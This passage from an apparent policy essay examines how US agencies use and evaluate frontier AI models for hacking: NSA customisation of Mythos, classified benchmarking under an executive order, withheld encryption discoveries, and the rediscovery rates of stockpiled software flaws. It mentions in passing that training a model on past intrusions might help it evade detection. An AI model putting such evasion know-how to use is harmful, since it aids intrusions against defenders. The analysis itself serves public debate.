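An agency with a secret model might still do some of this. It would want to measure its model against the best commercial ones, if only to learn how much of its lead was left. It would also want to know what foreign hackers could soon do, since Anthropic estimated in the spring that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months. The tests on Microsoft software fit this explanation well, because the NSA was explicitly comparing tools.

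The agency may also have wanted speed. Only a few people might have clearance for a secret model, while everyone else at the agency could start working with a commercial one immediately. That would explain the task force and why Kosiba wanted everything on the market.

The agency could also be buying commercial models as cover, so that rivals assume it depends on them. This explanation fits the record worst. The agency stayed off Anthropic's public list of Mythos users and declined to comment when reporters found out, which would be unlikely if it wanted rivals to notice its purchases. It also wouldn't need a company's engineers inside the building, where they might discover what it was hiding.

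The embedded engineers are also hard to reconcile with the other two motives. An agency would be unlikely to go to the trouble of customising a model that it only wanted to measure or to give to staff without the right clearance. If the Financial Times's sources are correct, the NSA wanted Mythos for serious specialised work and thought it worth the embarrassment of using a blacklisted supplier. The most likely reason is that it had nothing as good for that work. This conclusion covers only one American agency, and the case for it would be weaker if the newspaper's anonymously sourced report were wrong.

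### What an agency can add to a company's model

The main objection to the customer view is that it compares only models, while the success of a cyber operation depends on everything the operator has. Two organisations can run identical copies of Mythos and get very different results if one also has a stock of zero-days, years of intercepted messages and a hidden foothold in the target's network.

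Some of this needs no further training, because the software around a model can give it tools, such as a catalogue of unpublished exploits, a map of the target's network or a list of stolen passwords, and the model chooses among them as it works. Access may matter even more. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview a way into its simulated company network, and an agency that has had hidden access to a real network for years can give a model a way into that one.

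Further training on the agency's secrets might add more capability. For example, records of which past intrusions the victims noticed might help the model evade detection, which was a weak point for GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests. Outsiders can only guess whether such training would work, and how well.

Little is public about the classified versions of these models. Anthropic was the first of the leading companies to put its models to classified use, Axios reports, and OpenAI followed early in 2026. Google has signed a deal letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified operations, according to The Information. A classified version may just be the ordinary model running on an isolated network, perhaps with fewer refusals, so the label alone does not imply extra ability. The reported customisation of Mythos is the best sign of extra ability, but nobody has explained publicly what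 the engineers changed.

No one has publicly confirmed that a frontier model has been trained on classified data. Novotny raised a related possibility when he described how the command would avoid hitting hospitals and schools "if we train a model to go hack an entire country". He was explaining how existing military rules would apply, not announcing a project.

Those who hold the customer view can accept nearly all of this and reply that the underlying model still comes from a company. The agency's additions make a strong model more dangerous but would do far less for a weak one, so the agency has to keep getting new models from outside. It can use its exploits, maps and stolen passwords with a new model as soon as it connects them, which is one advantage of Cyber Command's plan to switch between suppliers. But if an agency has trained its secrets into one company's model, it has to repeat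 that training when a better model comes out, or stay with the old one.

The reply is convincing about who builds the best models, but even on its account, the strongest working system for a particular attack could be secret while its main component is on sale. The agency would not be alone in knowing that secret, however. If Anthropic's engineers really are customising Mythos inside the NSA, a few employees of a private company know part of what it can do there.

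## The case that knowledge about company AI is moving behind classification

People who hold the remaining view agree that companies build the best models, but they worry about who gets to know what those models can do. Until the spring of 2026, an outsider could usually pay for access to a leading company's newest model and test how well it could hack. By December, the US government had ordered a classified test of that ability, officials had reportedly told the government's main civilian testing body to stop publishing results, and Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in the internet's encryption that they declined to describe publicly.

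### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

Anthropic took the first step, without a government order, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the organisations in Project Glasswing. According to the Miami Herald, the company described Mythos as excelling "at identifying weaknesses and security flaws within software", and the first users, including Amazon and Microsoft, were to use it for defensive work.

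If Anthropic had released the model generally, attackers and defenders would have got it on the same day, and attackers can often exploit a flaw faster than everyone else can install a patch. A restricted release gives the makers of widely used software time to search their own products for flaws first. This advantage is temporary, since Anthropic thought comparable tools could soon be widespread.

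A model can be withheld from the public without its abilities being kept secret. Britain's AI Security Institute published its results for Mythos Preview while the model was still restricted. But the restriction kept outsiders from checking claims about the model. When more than 100 security experts called the Mythos models "not uniquely good" in a June letter, most readers had no way to run the model and test that claim.

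### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns cyber defence. Trump told agencies to harden their networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. He also ordered a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA would work with companies to find software flaws and distribute patches.

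Section 3 of the order, which covers new models, gave officials 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests for advanced cyber abilities, and to set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the process, and the order does not mention CAISI.

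Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn everything the government found out about the company's model.

The same officials had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The public may get the model much later, or never. The government's access is also subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which protect the company's trade secrets but give officials another reason to say nothing.

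Nothing in section 3 of the order "shall be construed to authorize" a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Defense One described the order as forbidding mandatory licensing, but this wording only stops officials from using section 3 as their authority for it. Congress could still create a licensing scheme, and officials could still restrict a model under another law. The government restricted two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ten days after Trump signed the order.

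NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of the same month on agencies' own use of AI, provides for a classified annex. The public may therefore be unable to read part of that policy, as well as being unable to see what the agencies' customised models can do.

### CAISI stops publishing

Before June, CAISI was the government's main public source of information on frontier models. It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. In May 2026, it announced that it would test more companies' models. Its new director, Chris Fall, called independent and rigorous measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

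CAISI also said in May that it had done more than 40 evaluations. The Miami Herald gives that figure as the number completed, not the number made public. Many of them were probably tests of American companies' models under private agreements. If so, the public was not seeing those results even before the order.

The most cited published evaluations are about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. CAISI reported shortcomings and security risks in DeepSeek's models in September 2025, and published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. In these reports, CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about flaws in software that anyone could download. The reports were much less useful for learning what the strongest unreleased American model could do.

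On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public should see.

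National security may not have been the only motive. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the halt as the last in a series of setbacks for the centre. In April the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the section of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The administration would have had little reason to delete a page naming the companies that had agreed to testing if it only wanted to protect dangerous test results.

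Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and said the country could not ignore the risk of adversaries stealing the technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. His office titled its press release *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), but in the letter he asked only that officials let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

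Budd also wrote that the order let the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the order's text is ambiguous. It gives the director "such a determination" right after a sentence that covers both the threshold for covered models and the sharing of results, and the phrase more naturally refers to the threshold. Budd, a senator from the president's own party, cited the Journal's article as his source for the halt at CAISI, which suggests that he learned of it from the newspaper.

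It is not clear whether CAISI has started publishing again. A lawsuit over the new testing framework suggests that the administration has not become more open in the meantime. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for government records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

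Officials can defend keeping a model's test results secret more easily than keeping the testing programme's rules secret. Companies have to know at least some of the rules to take part, so refusing to publish them mainly affects outsiders, such as voters, researchers and smaller developers who might one day be subject to them.

### The encryption warning

The events of late 2026 support this view better than anything in June, because this time the companies had discoveries that the government did not want circulated.

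Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact set up a private channel. It works because some mathematical operations are easy to perform but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, the oldest widely used system, relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two huge primes in an instant but cannot feasibly recover them from the product. Elliptic curve cryptography relies on a different problem and is the default in modern browsers and phones. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but people trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed.

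A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been issuing replacements, called post-quantum standards, since 2024. Governments and companies had expected the change to take years.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. These disclosures stayed secret for months. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

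On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers saw little practical danger, because the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers and the government, then published it for others to examine.

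Two days later, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Sabin notes that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

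The accompanying guidance did little to settle the matter. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods that the government has not approved, including some common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had weakened them. The agency also suggested RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch. That advice would make little sense if the agency thought RSA was completely broken, but it is compatible with an attack that makes shorter keys easier to break.

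Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call in a joint statement. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, went further on social media. He wrote that his company had been briefed and that "it's a big deal", and when people asked which systems to worry about, he singled out RSA and elliptic curve cryptography (Sabin and Olson, 2026, *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*). For a few days, the most specific public guidance on the national security warning came from his posts.

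Others guessed, including Tangermann (2026), whose headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributed a claim to the NSA that it had not made. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and shares in security companies rose. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), whose title comes from a US official's attempt to calm people.

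On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the attack that Anthropic had published that week. The companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, the public cannot work out how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

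Within one week, Anthropic published a cryptographic attack that was harmless in practice and withheld another that was presumably more harmful. If companies keep to this pattern, readers and foreign intelligence agencies will learn to treat silence as a sign that a discovery matters.

### What the NSA asked of the companies

VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause work on this kind of mathematics, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, so the government could not be sure the work was safe with them.

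The next day, two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November.

The NSA was also considering lasting rules, according to the same sources. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptographic work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking result. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for private employees on its own secret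 projects, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Its denial deserves some weight because the reports rest on anonymous sources, and the New York Times, Reuters and Axios may have spoken to some of the same people.

But the companies' public remarks fit the reports better than they fit the denial. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to determine "who sees what when". In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They would have had little reason to cite it if nobody had asked them to slow down.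 The NSA probably made an informal request that the companies followed, and it probably does not regard this as slowing AI.

VandeHei makes a broader and, if true, more important claim: the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it. He does not name the models or explain what rejection involved, and the only well-documented case is the June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If there were others, the officially voluntary framework works more like a licensing scheme, and outsiders cannot challenge its decisions because they do not know which models the administration has stopped.

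The episode does not show whether the NSA has a secret lead in codebreaking. The agency had good reason to fear that China would steal the weaknesses if it had not known about them, and an even stronger reason to want the companies to stop if it was already using them to read foreign messages. VandeHei writes that the companies' progress "spooked" the NSA, which suggests surprise, but the agency would also have been alarmed if its best secret was about to come out.

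### The argument for secrecy

Supporters of classified evaluation can argue that public reports help thieves. A foreign intelligence service can use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to decide which company to rob and which model to steal. Criminals can learn from it which parts of an attack they can now leave to AI. As Sabin and Olson point out, a new codebreaking algorithm becomes a prime espionage target as soon as it exists, however responsibly its discoverers behave.

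Knowing that something is possible can help a rival. A team looking for a weakness in a cipher may give up after a month if it does not know whether one exists, but it will keep going if it knows somebody has found one. The December warning gave every government with a strong model a reason to search. American officials presumably accepted that risk because defenders would not have hurried without a warning, but they had reason to reveal as little else as possible.

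Encryption is also much slower to repair than ordinary software. A software maker can often fix a zero-day within days or weeks. A separate order that Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Some equipment keeps the same built-in encryption for its whole working life. An attack published in 2026 could remain useful for years, and it would also work on messages that spies recorded long before its publication.

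Secret tests can also be better tests. If the questions are public, developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores unreliable. A classified benchmark can include real unpatched flaws and copies of the government's own networks, which no public test could safely use. And a company may let testers see more of an unreleased model if the testers are legally bound to secrecy.

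### The argument for publication

Opponents reply that such secrecy mostly restrains the people who would fix the problem. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that both industry leaders and independent experts think research controls would harm national security.

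Such controls may harm cryptography more than other fields. The only reason to trust a cipher is that capable people have tried hard to break it and failed. If the strongest models are not allowed to attack the new post-quantum standards, the world will move its secrets to systems that have not been tested as well as they could be. Anthropic's published attack did no practical damage, but the company said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics those standards use, which is useful to know before the move is complete.

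Defenders also need details to decide what to do first. A bank with thousands of systems cannot replace all its encryption in a week. It would help to know whether RSA or elliptic curve cryptography is in more danger, whether longer keys are enough for now, and roughly how much an attack would cost. None of this was clear from the December statements.

The rules under discussion would be particularly hard on foreigners. American AI companies employ cryptographers from many countries, and one of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some of these cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it. Allied governments would be in a similar position if Washington judged a model dangerous to software they also use and did not tell them why.

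The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and it already uses company models. Under the June order, its director also decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered, and under the proposals the agency would see codebreaking results before anyone else. When it learns of a serious weakness, it can benefit if the repair is delayed. It may never abuse that position, but outsiders cannot tell because they cannot see the evaluations.

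Members of Congress can sometimes see classified material, but classification makes public argument difficult. When an anonymous official contradicted Senator Warner about the Mythos test on classified systems, voters had no published result to check either account against.

The secrecy is also incomplete. The British institute and Irregular have both published scores for recent OpenAI models, and Irregular did so without describing the flaws its tests found. A supporter of classification could argue that the public therefore loses little when the American government keeps its own results secret. An opponent could argue that CAISI could follow the example of these reports and publish scores without publishing methods.

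The argument for publishing the results of ordinary hacking tests is stronger than the argument for keeping them secret. A score alone gives an attacker very little help, and nobody has publicly shown that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped anyone break into anything. The good reasons for secrecy apply to exploits, unpatched flaws and copies of classified networks. A report can leave those out, but the reported instruction to CAISI stopped the reports altogether.

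Codebreaking is a harder case because even the bare result gives rivals a clue. How much secrecy helps depends on how rivals would otherwise get the discovery. If China would need to steal it, limiting access and improving security could delay China for a long time. If Chinese models will find the same weaknesses on their own about 90 days later, secrecy protects the internet for only three months. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, do not expect to finish replacing the encryption on their own systems until the first half of 2027.

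## Whether rivalry in cyberspace rewards hiding or revealing

Outsiders can do little more than guess how soon a rival would repeat a codebreaking discovery. But researchers have counted how often someone finds an ordinary software flaw that another party already knew about, and their figures help show which secrets are worth keeping.

### Why exploits lose their value

A missile still works after an army parades it through the capital, and although rivals can study the photographs and build better defences, this takes years. An exploit, however, may stop working within days once the software's maker learns of the flaw. Vice's *It's time to stop comparing exploits to physical weapons* adds that people can send each other exploit code in a text file, and that anyone can look for flaws in widely sold software.

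Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in both degree and kind, because their ability to cause harm is temporary. He writes that how long a cyberweapon stays effective depends on the type of flaw, the access it needs, its payload (the part that does the damage), the attacker and the defender. The same exploit might work for a week against a bank that installs patches promptly and for years against a factory that never does.

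Smeets concludes that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing them. It may also explain why states have deployed cyberweapons less than espionage tools. A spy can use an exploit as soon as it works, whereas an exploit meant for sabotage may expire unused while its owner waits for a war.

An exploit that nobody notices can work again and again, though some writers have argued that a cyberweapon works only once. Hall and Rowe reply in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that before the weapon stops working, the victim has to detect the attack, find the flaw, take the malicious code apart to learn how to recognise it, and write and install a patch.

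### Two measurements from before AI

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American policy institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day flaws from 2002 to 2016, along with exploits for them. About 40% of the flaws were still unknown to the public. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) gives the average life of a flaw as 6.9 years and the median time to build a working exploit as 22 days. According to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, a quarter of the flaws lasted less than a year and a half, a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, and nothing about a flaw predicted whether its life would be short or long.

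RAND found that outsiders discovered and made public 5.76% of the hidden flaws over a year, and under 1% over 90 days or less.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate using a different method. They collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. At least two different parties had found 12.7% of these flaws. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome (195 of 1,798 flaws) and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352), but for OpenSSL it was only 2 flaws out of 57. An earlier version of the paper gave higher figures for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it had counted cases where Google's own testing software reported the same flaw twice.

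Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their rate and RAND's to differences in data and method. RAND started with flaws that their finders were keeping secret and checked whether those flaws had become public. It could not detect cases where a foreign agency had found the same flaw and also kept it secret, so its rate is probably too low. Herr's team started with flaws that someone had already reported. People hunting for rewards often search the same popular programs with the same tools, and they presumably report the easier flaws first, so this rate may be too high for an agency's best exploits. But the team also stopped counting when the maker published a patch, which lowers the rate by leaving out anyone who would have found the flaw later.

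RAND's collection looks more like a government stockpile, so its rate is the better guide to such a stockpile, as long as readers treat it as a minimum. There is also a little direct evidence from a leak of NSA hacking tools by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. The leak included five serious flaws, one of which other people had already found. Herr and colleagues calculate a rate of 20% from this but advise scepticism, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

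Both measurements date from when people found flaws by hand or with fuzzers, programs that feed software junk data until it crashes.

### What happens if AI raises the rate

Suppose other people find a share *r* of all hidden flaws each year. After *t* years, the share still secret is (1 − *r*)^*t*. After five years, about 75% of a stockpile is still secret if *r* is 5.7%, close to RAND's rate, but only about 33% if *r* is 20%, close to the rate for Android.

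An attack that chains several flaws is more fragile, because a patch for any one of them can break it. The last column below gives the chance that a chain of three flaws is still intact after a year, if others find each flaw independently.

| Yearly rediscovery rate (*r*) | Still secret after 1 year | Still secret after 5 years | Three-flaw chain intact after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 84% |
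| 20% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 13% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.03% | 0.8% |

The 50% and 80% rows are only illustrations, since they far exceed anything in the 2017 studies. The formula also overstates how long stockpiled exploits last. At 5.7% it implies an average life of about 17 years, far longer than RAND's 6.9, so exploits probably stop working for other reasons too, such as a maker rewriting old code for reasons unrelated to security. A later RAND study, which used a public catalogue of known flaws, found average lives of only about three years even in IT infrastructure, where flaws lasted longest.

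AI could raise *r* by making searches easier and by leading people who use similar models to the same flaws. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about fuzzers, arguing that malicious parties are more likely to also be using a tool when it is widely available. But the rise might not last. If software makers run good models over their old code and fix the flaws they find, the remaining flaws will be ones those models miss, and *r* should fall until better models come out.

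An agency that finds a flaw can hoard it, use it now or get it fixed. A high *r* reduces the value of hoarding most. An agency that wants an exploit ready for a war in five years has a good chance of keeping it secret when *r* is 5.7%, but almost none when *r* is 50%. At the higher rate, it would do better to keep a small stock and find new flaws when it needs them, which AI also makes easier.

An agency loses less by disclosing a flaw when *r* is high, because it would soon have lost the flaw's advantage anyway. Technology Decisions, in its report on the RAND study, quotes the argument for stockpiling that disclosing a flaw gives an advantage to adversaries who did not know about it, since they can patch it and keep their own secret flaws in reserve. That argument weakens as *r* rises, because adversaries are more likely to know about the flaw already.

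An agency's choice between exploiting a software flaw early and disclosing it depends on whose computers run the software. If only a foreign army uses a certain router, the agency has good reason to break in at once. If hospitals and ministries in the agency's own country run the software, they remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw for as long as the agency keeps it secret.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

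About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language, so almost every country has reason to want it fixed. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers patched a set of flaws, called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell*, by Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues at the security company Wiz (2026), traces the flaws to the way PHP handles fatal errors such as running out of memory. Such an error can leave corrupted data that a later request may reuse. Every version of PHP from the previous decade had at least one of the flaws.

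Several parties found them within months of each other. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported the flaws on 11 August, and OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them while auditing PHP. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* adds that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz made its discovery independently. If an agency had been hoarding these flaws for ten years, it would have lost them in a single season. (There is no public sign that one was.)

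An outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's security team could not agree on a fix that would not break other software, and it knew of no way to use the flaw to run commands on a server. Tzadik and colleagues write that the exploit was at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that AI models let them build and adapt working versions in hours. For this flaw, AI mainly helped by showing how dangerous it was. An agency that had worked out the exploit in 2024 could have kept a valuable secret even though the developers already knew about the flaw.

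The companies kept quiet for about two months while the developers prepared a patch. Then rumours appeared on social media on 19 October, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit. The PHP Foundation also accused another firm, Chainguard, of releasing the fix early, which gave attackers a chance to study it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, two days before the rumours. Whoever made those attempts may have heard about the flaws privately or found them independently.

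The exploits kept some value after the patch. PHP's developers no longer update versions older than 8.2, and Greig cites a Cisco Talos estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a fix. A week later, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported at least six successful intrusions. The security firm Dream alleged that a Chinese group had combined the PHP exploit with a Linux flaw to compromise servers affiliated with the US government.

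A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. WordPress, a popular program for building websites, fixed a serious flaw in July, and people were circulating sample exploits within hours. Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher had found the flaw, reports real attacks in less than two days. For a short period after disclosure, the users who are slowest to install the patch are therefore worse off than before, and AI that can turn a patch into an exploit makes that period more dangerous.

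### A flaw, a method and a model

An agency that uses AI to find flaws has at least three things to hide, and they last for different lengths of time.

A leak, a patch or one careless intrusion can destroy most of a security flaw's value overnight, but an agency that can no longer use one flaw can still use the others it knows about.

A method for finding flaws can stay useful longer than any single flaw. Tzadik and colleagues describe four exploitable flaws that share a pattern in PHP's error handling, and they know of other variants. Someone who had privately noticed that pattern years earlier could have used it to find a new flaw each time an old one stopped working. An intrusion does not directly reveal the method behind it, but a defender who collects several exploits may see what they have in common, and the attacker then loses much more than one flaw. PHP's developers fixed the problem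 at its root, which removed all the variants at once.

An attack reveals less about the AI model that carries it out than about the method used. A victim can study an intrusion for months without learning much about the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agency is more likely to lose its lead in models because someone else catches up than because its attacks expose them, and companies now release better models every few months.

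These lifetimes affect each other. An agency whose model is well ahead of everyone else's can find flaws that others miss, so *r* is low for those flaws. When public models reach the same level, many more people can find those flaws, and much of the stockpile may become useless at about the same time. An agency that uses the same commercial model as everyone else should expect others to find many of the same flaws soon, unless it adds something of its own, such as secret data or a better method.

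Rivalry probably gives the strongest reason to hide the method, at least if someone could explain it in a page or two. A rival that learned the method could use it to find new flaws and to fix a whole class of flaws in its own systems, whereas learning of one flaw would let it fix or exploit only that flaw. The agency also has to protect its model's weights from theft, but it has less reason to hide that it has a good model. A rival that hears about the model may search its own systems harder, but it still won't have the model or know which flaws the agency has found.

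### Green and Long on when states reveal

Political scientists have studied the same choice for other weapons. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, winter 2019/20) examines clandestine capabilities, which are military capabilities that rely on secrecy to be effective. Revealing such a capability helps adversaries counter it, but hiding it brings the state no political benefit, because adversaries do not know how strong the state really is. Green and Long's earlier *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that would automatically destroy the world after an attack, but has not yet told anyone.

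Most earlier scholars thought that states had few incentives to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long qualify this view for long peacetime competitions, arguing that a state is more likely to reveal a capability it can duplicate, because losing it would do less harm, or one that the adversary may be unable to counter.

A rival that learns the details of an exploit can patch the flaw, and developing a replacement could once take a skilled team months. Both are reasons for secrecy, but AI weakens the second. A state whose model produced new exploits every week could give one up in public to prove what it can do. Without such a demonstration, rivals may not believe a state's claims about its hacking skill, because such claims are easy to make.

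General skill at hacking does better on both counts. It does not depend on any one exploit, and no patch removes it. If *Conceal or Reveal?* is right, officials should be fairly willing to talk about their country's general abilities but unwilling to discuss particular tools. Kosiba did roughly this in August, when he spoke of AI agents without naming a model or a target. An official who was bluffing would have spoken the same way, so such remarks are weak evidence of how good the agents are.

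A revealed technology may also spread. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this risk in *Correspondence*, an exchange about the article. The risk matters more for AI methods than for large weapons, because a rival may be able to copy a method without building a new industry.

### What a state gains by revealing

A state can reveal a capability to make a rival waste money, as well as to deter attacks. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes how a state can provoke competitors into spending on defences against something they only partly understand. War on the Rocks lists the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft among the successful American uses of this approach against the Soviet Union. The approach is less attractive in cyber operations, because an American disclosure may push a rival to spend more than it wanted on securing its networks, but those networks are then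 harder for American spies to enter.

Allies want evidence that a stronger partner can protect them. The partner can offer them defensive tools fairly openly, as OpenAI has done with NATO. Sharing an exploit is riskier, because more people could leak it or use it carelessly. Smeets argues that the short lives of cyberweapons change the incentives for cooperation on offence. Two allies with the same exploit, for instance, have to agree on who may use it first, since one ally's use could make it useless to the other.

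Funding gives cyber commands another reason to publicize their work. Smeets notes that military cyber programmes need a different funding structure from conventional weapons programmes. An air force can show legislators the aircraft they paid for, but a cyber command has to keep asking for money to replace capabilities it never showed publicly. It can brief some legislators in secret, so it does not strictly need publicity, but a public success helps persuade the others.

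Secrecy may make recruitment harder. Wiz, Calif and OpenAI all took public credit for the PHP discoveries, and an ambitious researcher can build a career on work like that. An agency that hides its best work has to persuade the same researcher to give up the credit, usually for less pay.

The most practical reason to reveal a flaw is to get one's own systems patched. Rival states run much of the same commercial software, so a government often cannot protect its own computers without protecting its rivals' too. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and publicly took credit for reporting it. The agency gave up a possible way into foreign computers, but it protected American ones and got good publicity.

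### How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

In the United States, several agencies make this decision together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Ablon, in a talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, groups the "equities", or competing interests, into defence; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and international partnerships. Herr and colleagues explain that the risk of rediscovery matters a great deal in this process, because keeping a flaw secret is safer if nobody else is likely to find it and use it against Americans.

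In November 2017, the White House published its rules for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. Agencies submit newly discovered flaws to a review board, which includes civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury as well as the intelligence agencies, and the NSA acts as its secretariat. The board generally favours disclosure and reviews the flaws it has decided to keep secret each year. But agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can restrict what the government may disclose, so an agency that buys an exploit may be unable to reveal the flaw behind it.

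Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, described a similar process in 2018 that also starts from a presumption of disclosure. In China, by contrast, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them since September 2021. Researchers outside China have argued that the Ministry of State Security can see these reports, which would give its hackers a head start on flaws that other people found.

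The American process works well when agencies find flaws slowly and the flaws last for years. A yearly review makes sense at the rediscovery rate RAND found. If the rate were 50% a year, other people would have found half of the retained flaws before the board reviewed them again. The board would also struggle if it started receiving hundreds of serious flaws a month found by AI models.

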